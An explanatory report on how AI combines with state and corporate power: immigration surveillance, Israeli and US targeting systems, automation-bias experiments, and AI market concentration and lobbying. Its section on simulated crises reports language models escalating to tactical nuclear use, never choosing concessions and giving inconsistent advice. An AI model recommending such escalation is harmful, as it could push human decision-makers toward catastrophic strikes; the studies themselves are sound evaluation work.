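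### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The United States has courts, elections and a free press, but its immigration authorities have adopted many of the same tools. They also began combining records that the law had kept separate. In April 2025 the tax authority, the IRS, agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people it wanted to deport. Court filings show that ICE requested addresses for about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 in August. In November a federal judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, suspended the arrangement, and in February 2026 she found that the IRS had broken the law on taxpayers' privacy about 42,695 times.

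Governments could match two lists of names long before they had AI. The main obstacle to using tax returns to deport people had been legal, and US officials overcame it by signing an agreement. A court did act as a check, but only after ICE had the addresses.

AI plays a larger part in choosing and identifying people. A contract record from April 2025 shows ICE paying the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system meant to help decide whom to arrest first and track who had left the country. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026, based on a user guide, that another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows possible targets on a map, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be right.

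US immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people's faces in the street and search government collections for a match. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. In an inventory of its AI systems published that month, the Department of Homeland Security classed the app as high-impact. Federal guidance required agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying such a system, but ICE had not done so. The department says the app is lawful and sets a high threshold for a match.

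How officers act on a match matters more than the threshold. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treat a match as "definitive", and that an officer may disregard a birth certificate that contradicts it. In an Oregon case, an officer testified that the app had returned two different names for the same woman. If officers follow the rule Thompson described, they have removed the quickest check on the software, the person's own papers. A lawyer and a judge may still correct a mistake, but the person could be in detention by then.

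It is much less clear that AI has increased the number of deportations. ICE removed 409,849 people in the fiscal year 2012, when it had none of these tools, though border agents had already caught many of them, so ICE did not have to search for those people. The agency has also added people at the fourth step, as Xinjiang did. In January 2026 it said it had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in a year. AI probably helps those officers find people who live far from the border and have no criminal record to lead the police to them. Contracts and court papers can show that officers use the tools, but estimating how many arrests depend on them would require a comparison like the Chinese one, between similar offices with and without the software.

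### Repression without AI, and AI without repression

Surveillance fits the causal version of the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power, since a stalker with a face-matching program cannot imprison a city's residents. It is harder to tell whether the harm would be small without the AI.

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, did serious harm with paper records and informers. West Germany bought the freedom of about 33,000 political prisoners between 1963 and 1989, according to the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archives. Stasi interrogators threatened to have prisoners' children adopted, and several hundred prisoners killed themselves. Much of the harm from government control therefore comes from unchecked power, with or without AI.

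AI lets a government watch more people with less labour, including people whom no informer knows, at a cost that a poor state can afford. If the Chinese results are right, it also prevents some protests. This harm is easy to undercount, because a government that deters people from gathering may arrest fewer of them than a clumsier one, and so look milder if judged by its number of prisoners. But a government can know a great deal about its opponents and still lose to them. In the winter of 1989–90, East German citizens occupied the offices of one of the best-informed secret police forces in the world. Whether AI could also replace the people who carry out a ruler's orders is a separate question.

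Many states have AI surveillance tools and hold fair elections. In the export data, mature democracies made an average of 18.2 purchases each, against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Beraja and colleagues found no rise in mature democracies' purchases from China during unrest, and no clear decline in the quality of their elections after they bought the tools. An election index would not detect wrongful arrests or heavier surveillance of a minority. But the findings are evidence against the idea that buying the software is enough to turn a democracy into a police state.

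Police in a democracy also have good reasons to want it. No officer can memorise thousands of wanted faces, and a program that finds a rapist or a missing child in a crowd saves labour, which the public would welcome. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and led to 962 arrests, with ten false alerts. Eight of the ten concerned Black people, which is worrying even though the number is small. The record is much better than the error rates in the invented example above would suggest, partly because the police search for a limited list of people and an officer is supposed to check each alert before acting.

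Courts have helped limit how police use facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The same year, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false match. A 2024 settlement barred them from arresting anyone based on a match alone.

Supporters of police use take cases like these as evidence that a democracy can keep the benefits and correct the abuses. Opponents reply that the cameras and linked databases will remain under a government that ignores the rules. The risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly a government can abandon the rules. The IRS handed over the 47,000 addresses four months after signing the agreement.

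## What does AI change when armed forces use it?

An army that uses AI to choose targets goes through the same four steps as a police force that uses it to choose suspects, from collecting data to acting on what the system flags. But nobody can appeal against an air strike, so someone has to catch any mistake beforehand, and that person nearly always belongs to the same army.

### From phone records to a bomb

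The fullest public account of such a decision comes from Gaza. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used a system called Gospel to help pick out buildings and another called Lavender to help pick out people, according to IEMed (2025), a research institute in Barcelona. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe how the army used the second system.

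The process starts with surveillance. Hundreds of soldiers and analysts in the army's targeting directorate combine drone footage, intercepted messages and data on people's movements, according to the British defence think tank RUSI. The officers said Lavender compared what the army knew about each man in Gaza with what it knew about militants, and gave him a score from 1 to 100. If the score was above a threshold that officers had set, his name went on a list.

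An officer then checked the name. In an extract reprinted by Longreads (2024), one of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure that the target was male, and that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". The Conversation notes that another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when the man came home, often to his family.

Officers also had to estimate how many other people were in the building and check that number against a limit. One source said the limit for low-ranking militants was 15 to 20 civilians. He added that the army did not want to "waste expensive bombs on unimportant people" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024). It therefore often used cheap unguided bombs, which could bring down the whole house.

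In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked afterwards who a strike had killed. Abraham's sources said the army dropped this check for strikes on junior militants to save time. In Leveson's terms, this removed the feedback from the control loop, because officers who never learn who they killed cannot find out how often their target list is wrong.

The officers said that Lavender had listed as many as 37,000 people. They also said the army had approved Lavender after finding it about 90 per cent accurate. Fortune (2024) repeated these figures but could not verify them. If both figures are right, about 3,700 people on the list were not militants.

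The army denies the central claim. In a statement reproduced in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine every target independently. According to The Jerusalem Post, it has also said that such tools "minimized collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

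Both sides agree that software combined the intelligence and that a person was involved before a strike, but they disagree about what that person did. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) think reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

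Outsiders cannot settle this, because nobody outside the army has counted the names on the list, tested its error rate or matched particular strikes to it. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the army's digital tools and concluded that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, but said it could not document when and where the army used them or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

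If Abraham's sources are right, the limit that commanders set on civilian deaths affected the death toll much more than the accuracy of the software did. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes on men from the list, and each kills the man and 15 civilian bystanders. If 90 of the men are militants, 1,510 civilians die, compared with 1,500 if all of them are. Fifteen was at the lower end of the reported maximum, and the average may have been far lower, but even with three bystanders per strike the totals would be 310 and 300.

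But the software may explain why commanders used the limit so often. An army that has to find each junior militant by hand cannot bomb thousands of them at home, even if its rules allow it. This interaction resembles the one in the invented welfare offices, where most of the harm appeared only when AI was combined with unchecked power.

### More targets and less time

The Israeli army's critics and leaders largely agree that AI has increased the number of targets the army produces. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 a day. A former intelligence officer, quoted by The Conversation, called Gospel, the army's AI targeting system, "a mass assassination factory".

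The United States has a similar system, the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses image recognition to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a study by Emelia Probasco at Georgetown University, which reports that before 2026 a unit of the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. They also cite a Bloomberg report that US commanders used Maven extensively in the 2026 war against Iran and got information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Kahn and colleagues regard such systems as a key reason the US could hit thousands of targets in a short time. Ukraine also has programs that combine battlefield data and recommend what to do.

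There is less public evidence about Maven's mistakes than about Lavender's. The published accounts give Maven's speed and staffing, but not how many of the targets in Iran it proposed, how many of its proposals officers rejected, or how many turned out to be wrong.

The machine's speed forces people to hurry in a missile defence battle, where a missile may arrive within a minute, but not when they are checking a list of suspected militants. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour a name, the list would take 37,000 hours, which 300 analysts could complete in about 15 eight-hour working days. The analysts would have had other work, and a man's whereabouts can change while an analyst reads his file, but whether he belongs to Hamas doesn't usually change in a few weeks. If the army spent only 20 seconds checking each name, it chose to, and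 it could have used the labour the software saved to check them more carefully.

Armed forces find it harder to refuse the speed AI offers when the enemy has it too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of submarines and missiles showed how AI could push a frightened government towards striking first, and faster targeting adds to that pressure. A commander who expects the enemy to find his launchers within minutes has a reason to fire them before anyone has checked whether a warning of attack is real.

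AI may also make it politically easier for governments to use force. The deaths of their own soldiers are part of what makes war politically difficult, but aircraft and drones had reduced those deaths well before AI began proposing targets. AI also reduces the number of people who need to take part. With 20 people in a targeting cell instead of 2,000, there are fewer who might object, resign or talk to a journalist, as Abraham's six sources did. This seems likely to make force easier to use, but the evidence is thin. Nobody has shown that a government started or continued a war because AI had cut the number of staff it needed.

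### Would the officer notice?

A human check is useful only if the person sometimes rejects the machine's recommendation. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept such recommendations without enough scrutiny. In 2003, it led to the deaths of three airmen when American Patriot missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for threats in two accidents. The automatic identification had failed, and the army's established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings.

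Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this kind of judgement on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They answered and then, in most rounds, received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right or wrong.

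People who knew least about AI changed their answer after an AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure was 25 per cent for people with some background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people are overconfident about a subject they know a little about. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. The percentages include both good and bad changes, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

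Those participants were members of the public. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as performance in practice. This suggests that training may help. However, the cadets were volunteers from one course, they took the test three years after the civilians, and no lives depended on their answers.

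Distrust of a machine can also kill. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. They also report that both cadets and civilians rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust the more common error. But this figure seems to include people who kept an answer that was already right. Roughly half of the 516 cadet trials must have involved correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections of it, although the cadets had got 77 per cent of their practice rounds right.

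The experiment probably makes automation bias look milder than it would be in a targeting cell. Its participants had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas an officer who receives a list of suspects sees the machine's answer first. The AI was also wrong half the time, and other research that Kahn and colleagues cite finds that people make more of these errors when the machine is nearly always right, because they stop looking. An army can also order its officers to trust the software more than it deserves. In that case, as Kahn and colleagues say, the fault lies with senior commanders, and training cadets to be sceptical won't fix it.

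### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces use Lavender and Maven to help decide whom to hit. Some defence ministries are also considering using language models for advice on strategy, where a bad recommendation could start or widen a war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still shape the options a leader sees.

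In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, run eight invented countries in a simulation. Most of the models escalated conflicts, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some began arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. All five models are now long out of date.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive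 one, and the opponent could not tell that it had done so.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. In 16 games, a side threatened the other with strategic nuclear strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases the accident rule raised a lesser strike or threat by GPT-5.2 to the highest level.

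GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The one game without nuclear use was an open-ended contest between two copies of GPT-5.2. Someone who tested the model only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safely cautious.

Payne's set-up encouraged escalation. Some scenarios included warnings that backing down could cost a country its allies or that an opportunity might not come again, and every game ended with a winner, which a real nuclear war might not have. The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended ones, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. No people played the same games, so we can't tell whether they would have done better. In a 2024 simulation of a crisis between the United States and China, Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national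 security experts, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

Whether a model chooses to launch nuclear weapons can depend heavily on the prompt. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026) tested nine models on a single move in a game that the instructions called academic. One side had nuclear weapons, the other could not retaliate, and launching always won. GPT-5.2 and three other models launched at least 83 per cent of the time, even when their side was already winning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs with an English prompt but in none with a Japanese prompt. Each figure comes from only 30 runs.

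In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put more realistic scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. The work came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the US military. In crises between states, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and recommended actual use less than 2 per cent of the time. The combined rate also depended on which country was asking, from about 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea.

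All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched almost every time in Touchent's game, where a strike brought certain victory. It used nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of Payne's games, which were long contests with a stubborn opponent. When Jensen and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about policy, it recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. These tests measure different things, so none of the percentages can be the chance that the model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

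The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants their advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and get opposite recommendations.

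An AI's advice does no harm until a state with nuclear weapons acts on it, so the risk fits the causal version of the claim that AI's harms come mainly from its combination with power. The general is supposed to check that advice, but it is most likely to sway him when he has little time.

### More strikes or better ones

Defenders of military AI can point out that people made terrible targeting mistakes long before it existed. In 1999 American planners who meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. They had mislocated the agency, and the databases meant to prevent such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old site. A program that compared the target's address with recent phone traffic might have detected the error, but one that relied on the same databases would have repeated it.

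RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate, because it can combine more intelligence about a target than they could read. Software could also help with legal review under the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A program can check every proposed target against a list of hospitals and schools, warn when the information is old, and record what the officer saw before approving the strike. A military lawyer could then reconstruct the decision, which is hard when it rested on one analyst's hunch.

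This argument is about the deaths per strike, while the critics worry about the total. If AI halves the number of civilians killed per strike but the army carries out three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians will die in total. Both sides could then be right about the facts. Whether the extra strikes are worth it would depend on what they achieve, and on whether the army would otherwise have used something worse, such as shelling a whole district.

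Military power is also dangerous without AI. American bombers killed around 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. By Abraham's account, the tools and the permissive rules came into use together in Gaza, so even an accurate count of the dead could not by itself show how much the tools added to the killing.

Better evidence would come from the armies' own records of each strike. These could show whether the target first came from software or a person, what the reviewer looked at and for how long, and whom the strike killed. Researchers could then compare the software's targets with those of analysts under the same limit on civilian deaths. They would also need the names that officers rejected. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking it.

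An army could test whether its officers catch false entries in its target lists by adding invented files, counting how many the officers approved, and removing them before anyone acted on them. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether the screeners notice.

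## Does AI concentrate economic power, and does that power become political?

Police forces and armies buy much of their AI from private companies that have economic power of their own, such as Palantir or the Chinese makers of facial recognition. A company with few rivals can overcharge its customers or cut them off. It can also spend its profits on getting the laws it wants. But a few companies can dominate a market without having much influence over politics, so market concentration and political influence each need their own evidence.

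### Why AI favours large sellers

A developer pays once to create a model and can then sell its use to any number of customers. If F is the fixed cost of creating the model, q the quantity sold and c the cost of serving each unit, the average cost per unit is F/q + c. The first term shrinks as sales grow, so among companies with similar models, the one that sells the most has the lowest average cost.

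Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model. It charges $3 per million tokens and spends $1 on the chips and electricity to process them, which leaves a margin of $2. It has to sell 500 trillion tokens to recover the $1 billion. If training cost $10 billion, it would have to sell 5,000 trillion at the same margin.

| Tokens sold | Average cost per million, $1 billion model | Average cost per million, $10 billion model |
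|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion | $21.00 | $201.00 |
| 500 trillion | $3.00 | $21.00 |
| 5,000 trillion | $1.20 | $3.00 |

According to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026*, Google's own models were processing almost 32 billion tokens a minute for customers' programs in the autumn of 2026. At that rate, Google would process the 500 trillion tokens needed to pay for the cheaper model in 11 days, and the 5,000 trillion needed to pay for the more expensive one in about 109 days. A rival with 1 per cent of Google's volume would need three years for the cheaper model and thirty for the more expensive one. Better models appear every few months, so the rival would probably never recover its money.

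Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than two, because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost again.

The number of firms that can survive also depends on the size of the market. If customers buy 5,000 trillion tokens a year at a margin of $2 per million, developers earn $10 billion a year to cover fixed costs. That could support ten companies that each spend $1 billion a year on new models, or one that spends $10 billion. We should therefore expect more concentration if the cost of developing models grows faster than sales.

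Anthropic's sales have recently grown faster than its spending on research and development. The prospectus it published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, gives the best public figures on what a frontier developer spends. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that revenue in the first half of the year was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, while research and development spending grew about fivefold. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or 15 cents per dollar of revenue. But Anthropic has made agreements, some of them conditional, for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If Anthropic ends up paying for most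 of these, its fixed costs could catch up with its sales.

The final training run, which produces the finished model, is only a small part of F. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about 10 per cent went on final training runs. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Final training runs accounted for 12 per cent of this kind of spending at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

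This makes it more expensive to lead and possibly cheaper to follow, since a company that can see what worked may skip many experiments. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to train MiniMax's own models. But Z.ai doesn't clearly fit the pattern, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

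Established companies also benefit from data and distribution. They learn from their users' questions and corrections, and they can offer new products to people who already use their old ones. Google can offer its Gemini chatbot through its search engine, its browser and Android phones, and the Gemini app now has a billion users. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on other companies' devices. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, barred it from making exclusive deals of this kind for search or for Gemini, to keep it from capturing the AI market as well. But he refused to make it sell its browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search.

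### From chips to applications

Nvidia designs the chips that supply more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips for Nvidia and its rivals. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data do not cover every chip.

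Google has about a quarter of all the computing capacity sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Google has begun to supply these chips to other companies' data centres, so the most concentrated part of the industry may be getting a serious second supplier, although that supplier is already a large, established company.

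Many AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, depend almost entirely on the five big owners for computing power, according to Epoch AI. Building an alternative is expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. Computing power is also scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not meet full demand. In a shortage, the owners of the chips choose who can use them, as well as setting the price.

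The cloud market, where companies rent computers of all kinds, is less concentrated than the ownership of AI chips. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports estimates by the market researcher Synergy Research Group that Amazon had 26 per cent of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Their combined 61 per cent is slightly below the 63 per cent in Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* reports that SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, and Anthropic have entered the top ten, with 3 per cent and 2 per cent respectively.

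Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores more than 1,800. The world cloud market scores roughly 1,400 on Synergy's figures.

Global figures can overstate how much choice a particular customer has. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the British market. Those two shares alone add at least 1,800 to the sum of squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration. The authority found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched supplier each year, and concluded that competition was not working well.

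Among the companies that make AI models, revenue is concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as those two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Google and Meta are harder to compare because they put their models into products that earn money in other ways.

The developers are also tied to the companies they rent from. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* notes that both companies, like Microsoft, resell Claude and compete with it. After examining earlier deals of this kind, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned in January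 2025 that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor.

The owners of the computers have so far made more money than the developers. Google's cloud business had an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter.

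Many more companies sell applications built on other companies' models, and nobody publishes good figures for their market shares. These application makers depend on suppliers that may also be their competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The decision was understandable, and it shows how much an application maker can lose when a supplier restricts access. Windsurf could still offer its customers other models, so the restriction did less damage than it would have under a monopoly.

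### Evidence of competition

The leading AI developers have repeatedly overtaken each other, which should be hard to do to a monopoly. In mid-2023 Vipra and Korinek described OpenAI as the clear market leader, but the lead on capability tests has since passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's capabilities index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Fable was ahead on software engineering.

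Customers have moved too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was running at about $46 billion a year. OpenAI's was over $40 billion in August. Anthropic had caught up in eighteen months from far lower sales, which would be surprising if the simple version of the natural monopoly argument were right. But it had billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. Companies with rich backers can overtake one another, but this doesn't show that anyone else could join them.

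Developers of open-weight models limit how long the leading companies can charge a high price for any given ability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that these models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January, slightly further behind than in October 2025. The lag depends on the test, and Epoch puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other computer security tasks. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put one leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind American ones, while DeepSeek's own tests suggested two months.

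Open-weight models protect some customers from monopoly prices much better than others. A six-month-old model is good enough for a firm that wants to summarise its letters, but a bank defending itself against attackers who have the newest model may feel it has to pay for that model too.

The price of any given ability has also fallen quickly. In 2025 Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching the same score on the same test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. The decline has continued, at least at Anthropic, which says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5.

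Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they look, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its prices too. Anthropic said it had cut prices while preserving its margins. In the first half of 2025 it kept 12 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. A year later it kept 85 cents, or 66 cents after partner fees and marketing.

Even these margins do not prove monopoly, since a company with large fixed costs has to charge far more than each sale costs in order to cover them. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. It also had more demand than it could serve, which tends to keep prices up in any industry. The figures suggest that a small group of companies compete hard over models but rely on even fewer suppliers of chips and computers, and they do not yet show that one company will win.

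### From money to influence

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few firms often beat a large public in politics. If a law would cost three companies $1 billion each and save 300 million people $10 each, both sides have $3 billion at stake. But each company has good reason to fight the law, and the three can organise, while hardly any of the people who would benefit will write a letter to support it. Concentration in the AI industry should therefore increase the industry's political influence even if its total profits stay the same.

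The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato argues in *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026) that market power in AI can become the power to set rules, because companies that supply hospitals, banks and ministries make decisions about access and design that used to belong to public institutions. He explains how this might happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

New York's RAISE Act shows how companies can influence an AI law. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or weaken it. She signed it in December, after the legislature's leaders agreed to changes that brought it closer to a milder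 California law. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, but kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents.

The lobbying probably mattered, but Hochul had other reasons for wanting the changes. Matching California's law spares companies from following two sets of rules, and she may have sincerely thought a first law on a new technology should be modest. Nobody can know what she would have signed without the lobbying.

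One of the bill's sponsors, Alex Bores, was also running for Congress. In November 2025 he became the first target of Leading the Future, a political fund that had started that August with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. US law lets such funds spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they don't coordinate with a candidate. A fund like this can influence legislators even when its target wins, because others considering a similar bill know it might spend money to defeat them too.

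The AI industry's political spending is divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more regulation of AI. This makes the industry less likely to get whatever it wants, but it also means that rival AI companies are funding both sides of the argument over how to regulate them.

Political scientists disagree about how much political influence money buys. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed studies of campaign contributions and found little evidence that contributions changed how members of the US Congress voted. But donating does seem to help people get meetings. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group ask 191 congressional offices to meet some of its supporters, all of whom had given money to campaigns. The group told a random selection of the offices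 that these people were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to take part as those in the other offices.

The heads of AI companies already have access to political leaders that few donors could get. According to the Free Press Journal, Sam Altman held one-to-one meetings with heads of government at the G7 summit in June 2026, under a protocol that usually applies to states.

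None of these methods requires AI. The cryptocurrency industry built a similar fund for the 2024 elections and spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Oil companies and banks have lobbied for much longer. The evidence on campaign spending and lobbying therefore fits the idea that concentrated wealth is dangerous with or without AI. AI adds a new source of wealth and new laws to fight over.

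A government's dependence on an AI supplier is more closely connected to the technology. In August 2025 The Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September, after a review, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. No court or foreign government had managed to do this, and many people who worry about corporate power were pleased. But The Guardian also reported that the unit had already moved its recordings and planned to store them with Amazon.

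Microsoft's leverage was limited because the unit could switch to another provider. Elon Musk had much more leverage in June 2025, when he quarrelled with Donald Trump and threatened to retire SpaceX's Dragon, then the only American spacecraft certified to carry crews to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials who reviewed SpaceX's government contracts found most of them too important to cancel. The dispute suggests how much leverage an AI company could gain if a ministry came to rely on its models alone. A supplier's political power depends heavily on how quickly the government could replace it, which market share measures only roughly.

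It also matters who controls the supplier. After Anthropic lists on the stock market, its seven founders will decide by majority vote how to use a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic has said that control and capital need to be in fewer hands to reduce the risks of AI. Vipra and Korinek accept that a concentrated industry might be safer, since companies under less competitive pressure can spend more time on testing. But the founders' share makes it harder for shareholders to remove them if they turn out to be wrong.

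### Who gains from a new technology

Even if only a few companies develop AI, the gains could spread through higher wages or lower prices. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that this depends on who has bargaining power. They also argue that when workers produce more, employers will compete to hire them and raise wages only if the technology makes an additional worker more valuable.

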